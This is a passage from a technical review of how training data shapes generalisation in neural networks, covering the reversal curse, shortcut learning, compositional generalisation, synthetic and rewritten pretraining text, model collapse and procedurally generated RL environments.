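The obvious remedy is to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by reversing the words of each text while keeping names intact. "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" becomes "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". The reversed text is often ungrammatical, but models trained on both directions did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same compute.

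Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a language model to write extra training data, including rephrasings, reversals and inferences that connected several documents. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data and tested whether it could choose the right name for each description from four options. Without the extra data it scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it chose names that it had been trained to output after a description. With the extra data it was nearly perfect. This is strong evidence that including the tested wordings in training works, but the added text could state the tested facts in the tested order, so the result is only weak evidence that the model learned to reverse facts by itself.

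Lampinen and colleagues did find that models could reverse some facts without extra data when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may get some help with "eagles are a type of bird" from a separate statement that eagles have wings. Models fine-tuned on 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of this kind scored above chance on reversals, though they scored much higher when the training data also included model-written inferences.

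Changing the training task can also help a model learn the reverse of a fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them. On the celebrity facts, this gave reversal scores of 86% for BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and 45% for Gemma 3 4B, while ordinary next-token training gave scores near zero. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, the scores fell to 0%. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear relation between them. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although a more complex link remains possible.

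Models may be able to answer reversed questions without seeing every fact stated in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" to the fine-tuning data. A one-billion-parameter model then answered about half of the reversed questions, up from almost none. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report overcoming the curse with a different model design and no special data. If these results hold in large models, some of the failure comes from how models learn rather than from what is missing in the text.

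### Stored facts that newer models cannot recall

The problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction.

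GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple choice, where the models only had to recognise the answer. Recall was also much worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, even though the models had stored nearly as many of the obscure ones.

When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were especially large for obscure facts and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that improving how models use stored knowledge now offers more than further scaling. This may be less true of facts from other sources, because the tested facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in their training data.

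## Learning a rule when a shortcut also fits the data

Varied wordings of an invented fact included some on which the narrower solution failed, but sometimes the training data contain no such example. A shortcut, an unintended rule that fits the training data, can then give the right answer throughout training and fail only on new inputs. Li and Webb (2026) deliberately set up such a case in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* and found that more varied data could still lead models to the intended rule.

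### A shortcut that always works in training

Li and Webb trained models from scratch on a single task, continuing a pattern. Each prompt contains three tokens that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB, and then two new tokens that begin another example of the same rule. With words in place of the arbitrary tokens, "lamp river lamp, stone chair" should continue with "stone", and "lamp river river, stone chair" with "chair". The models used the design of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and had about 90 million parameters.

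Role-token bias is the share of the vocabulary that appears in only one role during training. At 0%, any word can be an A or a B. At 100%, half the words are always A and the other half always B, so a model can identify the rule from the third word alone, without checking which earlier word it repeats. For example, if "river" is always a B, a sequence that ends in "river" must follow ABB.

The reversed test swaps the two sets of words. "River lamp river, chair stone" still follows ABA, so the correct answer is "chair". A model that relies on the shortcut takes "river" as the third word to be a sign of ABB and answers "stone".

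Every model did well on new prompts of the kind it was trained on. Models with a 100-token vocabulary passed the reversed test when the training data had no role-token bias and failed it when the bias was 100%. Models with a much larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias. Every training set had 5 million distinct prompts, so the larger vocabulary increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

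At 100% bias, none of those 5 million prompts distinguishes the rule from the shortcut, yet the variety of the data still affected which one the models learned. This is probably because the shortcut requires a model to learn a role for every word, which means 100 associations with the small vocabulary and thousands with a large one. The rule, comparing the third word with the first two, is the same procedure however many words there are.

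This reasoning applies only to shortcuts that get harder to learn as the data become more varied, and some shortcuts don't. Approving any expense claim that has a receipt is about as simple a rule with a thousand kinds of receipt as with ten. The CoinRun agent's shortcut, running to the end of the level, also seems to stay simple as the data become more varied.

### Checking for the rule inside the model

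A model can pass an ordinary test without learning the rule, so Li and Webb also looked at its internal state. They averaged this state at the third token over many ABA prompts and did the same for ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the model's state and added the ABB average. If the model represents the rule separately from the words, its answer should switch to the one ABB would give. The flip rate is how often the answer switches this way.

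Without role-token bias, the flip rate was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% for 100, and close to 100% for 500 or more. Each model was measured when it first reached 95% accuracy, so the small-vocabulary models were already solving new prompts in some other way. With 100 tokens, the flip rate rose from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten. The ten patterns were also longer, at five tokens instead of three, so the number of rules may not fully explain the increase.

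The small-vocabulary models eventually developed a high flip rate when training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off. They were trained on unbiased data, so this result doesn't show that longer training would remove a shortcut that always works. A tiny two-layer model had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, while the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% at that stage. Li and Webb suggest that the tiny model lacked the capacity for the word-by-word solution.

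The network's design mattered less than the data. A simple network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, passed and failed the reversed test under much the same conditions as the transformer, but took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

However, a large vocabulary does not guarantee that a model learns the rule. In another task, models read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". When each word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute, the flip rate fell from 100% to 44%, even with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens.

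### Word order or grammatical structure

English grammar offers a more natural example of a shortcut. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. A model could learn from such examples to move either the first auxiliary verb, a rule about word order, or the main clause's auxiliary, a rule about grammatical structure. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The structural rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule begins the question with "Doesn't".

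In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions for which a structural rule and a word-order rule give the same answer, then tested them on sentences where the rules conflict. A model scores 100% on this test if it always follows the structural rule and 0% if it always follows word order.

The researchers also trained some models to copy statements unchanged. Some of these statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn sentence. Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. The researchers trained 50 models per dataset, each with a different random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the starting parameter values.

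None of the 50 models learned the structural rule when the training data contained no centre-embedded statements. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most models learned it. The questions were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from sentences that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues explain that in right-branching sentences, a model can find a verb's subject by looking at nearby words. In centre-embedded ones, it has to keep track of the subject across a clause of varying length, which is easier for a model that represents the sentence's structure.

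They found a similar pattern when models had to change verbs from the past to the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb should become "smiles" to agree with "zebra", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "smile". With the number of training examples fixed, most models failed on sentences like this one when 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, and most succeeded when 50% were.

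### Different results from the same data

All of these models scored 100% on familiar kinds of sentence, but models trained on the same data could behave in opposite ways on the conflicting ones. When the copied statements mixed the two types, some training runs swung between high and low scores. The runs that stabilized ended near either 0% or 100%, for example when 10% of the copied statements were right-branching. An average over seeds would therefore describe hardly any of the stable models, and a developer who tested a single model only on familiar sentences could not tell which rule it had learned.

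Diversity affected whether models learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues held the number of centre-embedded statements in the training data at 50,000 and varied how many distinct sentence structures those statements contained. With fewer than five structures, models applied the right rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, models reliably learned the structural rule.

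The researchers then repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded statements, and varied the structures in that 1%. High diversity again made training stable, but this time the models settled on the word-order rule. Adding variety to a dataset that mostly favours a shortcut can therefore make models adopt the shortcut more consistently.

### New combinations of familiar parts

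Shortcuts also cause failures on new combinations of familiar attributes. If every 3 in a set of training images is red and every 7 is green, a model can learn to name the digit from its colour, and it will then misidentify a green 3. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied such cases with images that vary in two labelled attributes, such as shape and colour. Each attribute has n possible values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other attribute. The model therefore trains on n × k of the n² combinations and is tested on the rest.

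They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch. With three values per attribute and two partners for each value, the network was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on new ones. Accuracy on some individual attributes fell much less. In one dataset, for example, it fell by only 3% for the orientation of a shape.

The researchers then paired each value with only one other value and quadrupled the number of images. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. Each colour always appeared with the same shape, even in the extra images, so a model could infer the shape from the colour.

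More varied data helped. Accuracy on new combinations rose when the researchers paired each value with more partners, and also when they added more values while keeping the dataset the same size. In the second comparison, each value appeared with all but one of its possible partners, so the share of combinations in training also grew, from two-thirds with three values to nine-tenths with ten. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having more values.

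When training included less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks did no better than guessing on the rest. Their accuracy passed 90% on most datasets only when training included more than 75%. At that point, the network's representation of a red square was close to the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "square". Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations add up exactly in this way, and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. However, the networks approached this structure only after training on most of the combinations.

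*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot learned a third of the possible commands from vocabularies of different sizes. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded on 29%. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands, 60 instead of 16, so either the number of words or the number of commands could explain the difference.

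### Whether scale is enough

A large enough dataset might provide enough variety without special design. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks can handle new combinations of modules at sufficient scale. Each task was a mathematical function built from a few modules chosen from a fixed set. The network received a description of the task and an input, and had to predict the output.

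With 16 modules and up to three components per task, the networks' predictions accounted for 95 to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on unseen combinations. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data.

Redhardt and colleagues scaled up the number of distinct tasks, each a combination of modules, and drew new inputs for every task throughout training. The choice of combinations also mattered. The networks failed on tasks involving a module that never appeared in training, and they did worse if one group of modules never appeared together with the others. They also did worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

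*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) reported a much worse result. Its models transformed coloured shapes on a grid, such as by moving them up, rotating them or mirroring them. They trained on single transformations and on pairs of them, with one pair left out for testing. The best model got 81% of grids exactly right on familiar tasks, but only 0.1% on the left-out pair. The other three models got no grids right on that pair.

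Training on ten times as many examples did not close the gap. The researchers also increased model size from 1 million to 25 million parameters to test whether scale would have the effect that Redhardt and colleagues reported, but the larger models did not help noticeably.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because each of these COGITAO experiments used only three transformations. That gives fewer than a dozen training tasks, and adding examples or parameters doesn't increase that number. COGITAO has 28 transformations, which allow 784 ordered pairs. A closer test of the claim about scale would train on many pairs drawn from all 28 and hold some out for testing.

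The kind of task probably also matters. COGITAO's transformations have to happen in the right order, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' score gives partial credit for close answers. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues used only transformations that move a shape, one of their models got 30 to 51% of grids right on new pairs. Even then, going from 100,000 to a million examples brought no steady improvement.

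### How far this applies to language models

Most of these networks were small and learned a single artificial task from scratch. A large language model is trained on text that uses common words in many roles, and centre-embedded sentences are ordinary English, so it is unlikely to make these particular mistakes. The thresholds of 500 tokens, 50 sentence structures or 75% of combinations probably don't apply to large models either. The experiments are more useful as evidence about which changes to a dataset matter.

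Li and Webb's models reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in large language models. The models developed the components that infer the rule from an example, but not the ones that large models use to apply it. Li and Webb also say it is unclear how the late switch from shortcut to rule would occur in a large model that is trained on mixed data and then post-trained.

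The image results apply less directly to language models, because a picture of a red square mixes colour and shape in the same pixels, while a sentence has a separate word for each. Separate words may make the problem easier, but they don't solve it. Redhardt and colleagues gave some networks an explicit list of a task's components, and the networks with too little capacity still failed on new combinations. Pretraining helps but doesn't remove the problem, at least for images. Uselis and colleagues found that two large pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, did better than a network trained from scratch, but still improved when the classifiers added to them were trained on more combinations.

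Older experiments with language also gave mixed results. In *\*-CFQ* (2020), models learned to turn questions into formal queries. More training data kept improving their performance on new combinations, but these remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger pretrained models, once fine-tuned, were generally no better than smaller ones at new combinations, or even worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

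### Quantity as a source of diversity

In *Rich data drive generalization*, Lampinen proposes that at least some of the benefit of larger datasets comes from their diversity, because larger datasets are usually more varied. He gives the example of a 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in a standard training corpus. The copies add up to about 3.5 million tokens but contain only 61 words of distinct text.

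He also argues that variation can help even when it seems unrelated to what a test measures. In an earlier experiment by Hill and colleagues, including Lampinen, agents that learned language by acting in a three-dimensional world handled new combinations of words well, while agents that learned the same tasks from still images of that world did much worse. Li and Webb's vocabulary result fits this argument, since adding words helped models deal with a confound even though none of the added prompts broke it.

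The best support for the hypothesis comes from experiments that change volume and diversity separately, as Uselis and colleagues did with images and Zhang and colleagues did with replacement rules. In most datasets the two grow together. The gains from more data in *\*-CFQ* could come from either, as could one of Li and Webb's results. When they increased the number of distinct training prompts from 200 to 100,000, the flip rate rose from almost 0% to 100%, but each added prompt was both another example and a new combination of words.

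## Synthetic and rewritten pretraining text

A developer who has run out of good web pages can have a language model write more text, with some control over what varies. The model can restate one page in ten styles, which varies the wording but adds few new facts, or it can add coverage by writing about topics that the web covers badly. Developers mostly generate textbook-like text from seed topics or rewrite existing web pages.

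### Generating textbooks from seed topics

The developer collects seeds, such as topics, keywords or outlines. A program puts each seed into a prompt that specifies a reader and a format, for example a chapter on friction for fourteen-year-olds, with exercises. A model then writes the text from what it learned in training, and simple filters remove faulty output before the rest is used as training data.

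Microsoft's phi models made this method well known. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, although it was much smaller than competing models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes its successor, phi-1.5, whose training data included about 20 billion new tokens generated from 20,000 topics in science, daily life and common sense. Apart from 6 billion tokens of filtered code, all of that data was synthetic.

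The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) argues that synthetic text, besides being clearer, is usually closer in format to what the model will have to write when people use it. If so, part of the benefit comes from making the training data more like the eventual use, and the model may be no better at handling text that is still unfamiliar.

### Rewriting web pages

A small, cheap model can rewrite existing text because the facts are already on the page, whereas a model that generates textbooks has to supply them itself. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) took passages from C4, a cleaned web crawl, and prompted Mistral-7B to rewrite them in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the rewriter often dropped information from longer ones. They then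 trained a new model on equal parts rewritten and original text, so that it would also learn to handle typos and untidy formatting.

Developers later extended the method to long documents. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a rewriter that rewrites a document in segments, using the earlier text as context, and joins the results. A separate check compares each rewritten passage with its source to detect changes in meaning. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes adapting the rewriter while the model trains. Each time the model stops improving, the developers retune the rewriter to favour faithful text that targets what the model has yet to learn, then add a new batch of rewritten text.

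### Results on other kinds of text

Maini and colleagues trained language models only on C4 and rewrites of it, then tested them out of distribution on 21 sections of The Pile, including scientific papers, books and posts from the forum Hacker News. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so halving perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69. The main model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained for 300 billion tokens on C4 mixed with question-and-answer rewrites. The baseline model was the same size and was trained on C4 alone, with twice as much distinct web text as the main model.

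The mixture reduced perplexity on The Pile, nearly threefold on some sections. Perplexity on held-out C4 rose by less than 1, so the model improved on unfamiliar text but got slightly worse on familiar text. The average gain is unclear because the abstract gives it as more than 10% and the main text as 50%. Some of the gain may also come from the rewriter's own knowledge. The model trained only on rewrites scored 44% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 34% for the one trained on web text. The researchers suggest that the rewriter had corrected errors in the text.

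Dropping the original pages barely changed benchmark scores but greatly raised perplexity on many sections of The Pile. In a smaller experiment, using 35 billion tokens of C4, question-and-answer rewrites alone scored 48.2% on eight general benchmarks, and rewrites mixed with C4 scored 48.4%. Perplexity probably rose because the rewrites contained few of the special characters, tags and styles of real web text.

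Adding Wikipedia-style rewrites to the question-and-answer ones slightly improved the average on The Pile but didn't help on the benchmarks. Replacing words with synonyms or deleting them at random, which are cruder ways to vary text, gave much worse perplexity than a mixture of rewrites and web text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared a baseline of unfiltered Common Crawl web text with three kinds of synthetic text: polished Wikipedia-like rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and generated textbooks. Each kind made up 33%, 67% or 100% of the training data. They measured average loss on 14 English sections of The Pile and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

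Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixing them with web text worked better. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-like rewrites was about 30%. The best share of question-and-answer rewrites fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew.

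The evidence on textbooks is less consistent. In small runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. In models with a billion parameters, a mixture with 33% textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with 67% stayed behind. Yet Kang and colleagues conclude in the same paper that textbook text often makes results worse, even when most of the mixture is natural text.

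The unfiltered baseline also makes the gains from rewriting hard to interpret. Rewriting a messy page into clear English cleans the data as well as varying it, so ordinary filtering might have produced some of the same speed-up.

### Results on benchmark averages

Most other comparisons report only average scores on standard benchmarks. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, rewrote web pages in many formats and styles. They then trained models on a mix of 40% synthetic text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama alone and 61.1% for the best rival synthetic dataset, Nemotron-Synth, at the same mixing ratio. With a billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the scores were 57.4% for BeyondWeb,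 50.7% for RedPajama and 54.3% for Nemotron-Synth.

The gap with RedPajama overstates the effect of rewriting, because the rewritten pages came from a better-filtered source. A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* controls for this. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Models that saw the same 10 billion tokens of filtered web text twice scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with rewrites of the same pages raised the score to 49.2%, which also beat the 46.2% from 20 billion tokens of web text with no repetition.

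The DatologyAI team also argues that diversity matters more in longer training runs. During a trillion-token run, the advantage of its varied rewrites kept growing, while that of rival datasets levelled off or declined. But the datasets differed in more than diversity. Cosmopedia, a rival collection of generated textbooks and stories, has only about 27 billion tokens, so it had to be repeated about 15 times to fill 40% of the run.

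*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting prompts more systematically. Its standard model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half from a high-quality selection of web pages. The baseline model trained on DCLM, the best of the curated web datasets tested, and averaged 13.77 out of 100 on 12 benchmarks. Scores are low because the models are small and briefly trained.

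| Web pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Plain paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, below the baseline, so changing a page's structure helped more than changing its wording. Using a rewriter with more than about a billion parameters usually didn't improve results further.

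Niklaus and colleagues found the best scores with 60 to 80% synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend for rewrites. The two studies used different source pages and prompts, but the choice of test probably also contributed to the difference. Training on too little natural writing worsens loss on many kinds of text, but it may hurt benchmark scores less because benchmark questions are mostly clean and well formed.

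*Kimi K2* compares three ways of training an early checkpoint of the model on text from Wikipedia, using accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Varied rewrites helped recall, as they did with invented facts, but here most of the gain came from the first rewrite. The paper doesn't report a token budget or mixing ratio for this comparison.

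Ten passes may also be a weak baseline. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) estimates that a token in a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, and that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is between five and six passes. If the formula applies to a model like Kimi K2, rewriting would probably have shown a smaller advantage when compared with two or three passes.

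Rewriting also takes computing power that could go into training. Maini and colleagues estimated that generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours, four times as many as training their 1.3-billion-parameter model took. *RePro* (2025) accounted for this by giving the web-only baseline the same total compute. A billion-parameter model trained on four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens of web text still scored lower in all five benchmark categories than one whose training data included rewrites.

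The comparisons in this group are good evidence that rewriting pretraining text improves small models' benchmark scores. But none of them defines how its tests differ from the training data, so they can't show how much of the improvement is on out-of-distribution inputs.

### How much of the gain comes from resembling the test

Many rewriting prompts produce questions with answers, a format that benchmarks also use. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with this "benchmark-format alignment". Their table prompt, for example, also asks for a question and answer about the table. Training on its output raised the score on SQuAD v2, which consists of questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over the baseline. SQuAD v2 is one of 12 tests, so this gain alone would add about 1.6 points to the average. For comparison, the researchers' best final dataset, also made of tables,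 raised the average by 3.4 points. Meanwhile, the score on HellaSwag, a test about how everyday situations continue, fell from 9.25 to 7.66.

*Rephrasing the Web* shows the same pattern. Models trained on mixtures with question-and-answer rewrites averaged 48.4% on the general benchmarks, while those trained on mixtures with Wikipedia-like rewrites of the same web pages averaged 46.7%.

Conversational style alone explains less. When the DatologyAI team raised the share of natural conversation in RedPajama from 3.7% to 50%, average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and almost all of that gain had appeared by a 20% share. But forum threads and transcripts don't closely resemble benchmark questions, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect from text that copies the test's format.

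Resemblance explains the gains on The Pile less well, because most of The Pile is not in question-and-answer form. Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that plain web text was closer to their test texts than any synthetic dataset was, yet models trained on the mixtures had lower loss. Format probably explains a good part of the improvement on benchmarks and much less of the improvement on other text.

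The rewrites might also contain test questions. Niklaus and colleagues searched for matching strings and found 735 contaminated documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original pages. This is only weakly reassuring, because string matching misses test questions that have been reworded.

For goal misgeneralisation, the content of the text matters more than its format. A faithful rewrite describes the same situation as the original, so it adds no distinguishing cases. Generating textbook-style text can add them, but only if the developer thinks to ask for them. Some developers now do this with documents about how an AI should behave.

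### Model collapse

Training on model output carries its own risk, which researchers call model collapse. Over successive models, rare topics disappear a few at a time while common ones survive, and each model's errors carry over to the next. Suppose one sentence in a million in a corpus mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces the corpus's frequencies perfectly. If it writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. A second model trained only on those sentences would then learn nothing about it, and neither would a third trained only on the second's output.

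Kang and colleagues summarise the early research on model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues formalised in 2023. Two papers by Dohmatob and colleagues followed in 2024. One found that even a single round of training on synthetic text raised perplexity significantly. The other reported that collapse could occur in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories when as little as 1% of the data was synthetic. Its theory suggested that larger models might reduce collapse but not prevent it.

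The main reply is that developers can keep their original web pages and add synthetic text to them, so the rare disease stays in the training data for every new model. The mixing experiments support this for rewritten text. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewrites at the scales they tested, and estimated that nearly every dataset with synthetic text would eventually give a lower loss than web text alone. Their textbook results fit the predictions of collapse better, which makes sense because a textbook generator has no source page to keep it close to real writing.

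None of these experiments used the new models to write the next training set, though, so they cannot show what happens after several rounds of generating text and training on it. Keeping a rare topic in the data also doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. Adding synthetic text shrinks the topic's share of the mixture, and Huang and colleagues found that small models in particular struggle with rare tasks.

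### Diversity lost in model output

A single round of rewriting removes some diversity. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 maths problems from each of several rewriter models. Of those written by Qwen 3, 7,619 opened with "Problem:". SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its outputs had complete solutions, but its text had 1,897 different openings and made better training data. The researchers attribute this to diversity, and across their datasets, rigid formatting correlated with lower scores (−0.29). SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically on rewriting, so diversity may not be the whole explanation.

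A rewriter's prompt can cause this kind of uniformity, but Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found a loss of diversity even without instructions. They studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They gave the models openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the next two to four tokens the models wrote with the original continuations.

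Their main measure is conditional entropy:

H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X)

X is the opening and Y is the continuation. H(X,Y) measures the variety among whole pairs and H(X) measures the variety among openings, so H(X,Y) − H(X) is the variety that the continuations add. The researchers used a version based on text similarity and converted it into an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training data and 219 when the model always chose the most probable token, which would reduce variety even in a perfect model. Sampling tokens according to the model's own probabilities raised the number to only 297, still 12% below the training data. Pythia and GPT-Neo fell short by about 8% with the same kind of sampling. A model that matched its training data exactly would show no gap under this sampling, so these models had learned a somewhat narrower distribution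 than the one in their data.

Continuations of two to four tokens are weak evidence of whether rare facts or unusual situations survive in longer text. A rewriting model also starts from a whole page, which may preserve more of the original variety than a three-token opening does. But most rewriting models have been post-trained, and *Rephrasing the Web* cites a 2023 study by Padmakumar and colleagues in which writing with a language model's help made content less diverse, particularly when the model was instruction-tuned.

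## More tasks against more examples of the same task

In post-training, a developer has to decide whether to add more examples of tasks already in the training data or new kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues found that very small models had to train on hundreds of letter-replacement rules before they could apply a new one, no matter how many examples of each rule they had seen. Researchers can use RL to make a similar comparison in real language models, because a program can generate as many examples of one task as they want.

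### Environments that generate their own problems

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 environments of this kind, which it calls verifiable because a program can check every answer. Each environment has an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator picks a length, fills the list with random numbers and inserts it into the template. The verifier sorts the same list with an ordinary program and compares the result with the model's answer.

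An answer that isn't a list of numbers gets a reward of −1, and a list of the wrong length gets −0.5. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)^10, where N is the length of the list and x is the number of positions the model got right. For a list of ten numbers, a perfect answer gets 1 and an answer with eight correct positions gets only about 0.11.

Sorting numbers doesn't require a language model, but the environments are meant to develop reasoning that carries over to other problems. In some, the verifier can check an answer without being able to find one. For example, the Sudoku generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the verifier only checks that the model's grid obeys the rules. The integration environment makes up a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

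Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand, adapting many from programming contests. They tried having language models write them, but the templates were sometimes ambiguous, the generators unreliable and the verifiers easy to confuse. Writing a new environment takes expert work, but an existing one can produce new problems with almost no extra effort.

### Keeping the problems at a useful difficulty

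An unlimited supply of problems doesn't help if they are far too easy or far too hard for the model. In this kind of RL, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training favours the answers with higher rewards. If a problem is so easy or so hard that all 16 answers get the same reward, the algorithm discards it.

RLVE therefore adapts the difficulty as the model improves. Every environment has numbered difficulty levels. In sorting, the length of the list at level d is roughly 3 × 1.1^d, which gives 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. Training starts at level 0. After at least 128 attempts at the hardest level so far, the program adds the next level if the model's accuracy there is 90% or more. It draws new problems only from the four hardest levels added so far. The levels advance separately in each environment, since a model may be good at sorting and bad at Sudoku.

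To test whether adaptive difficulty mattered, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, on sorting and multiplication separately. With difficulty fixed at levels 0 and 1, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, most problems were too hard for it to learn from. Adaptive difficulty provided the largest share of useful problems, and the model also did better on environments it had not trained on. The same was true when they trained on 256 environments at once. A fixed range of 0 to 20 gave consistently worse results, even though it included every level that adaptive training had reached.

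### From one environment to 256

For the main test, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each, 2,500 in total. They then made four training collections from the remaining environments:

| Environments | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The above, plus division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | The above, plus 12 others, such as finding the shortest path through a network |
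| 256 | The above, plus 240 others |

They trained four models on each collection with identical settings. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had no post-training. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters each and had already learned to reason step by step, one through SFT and two through further RL.

All four models became more accurate on the held-out environments as the collection grew. The paper shows these results as curves without exact scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

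This comparison is unusually good evidence about diversity, because the model trained only on multiplication never ran short of new problems. The model trained on 256 environments still did better on new tasks, even though it saw far fewer examples of each training task because the program chose an environment at random for every problem. Multiplication also didn't become too easy, since the difficulty adapted to the model.

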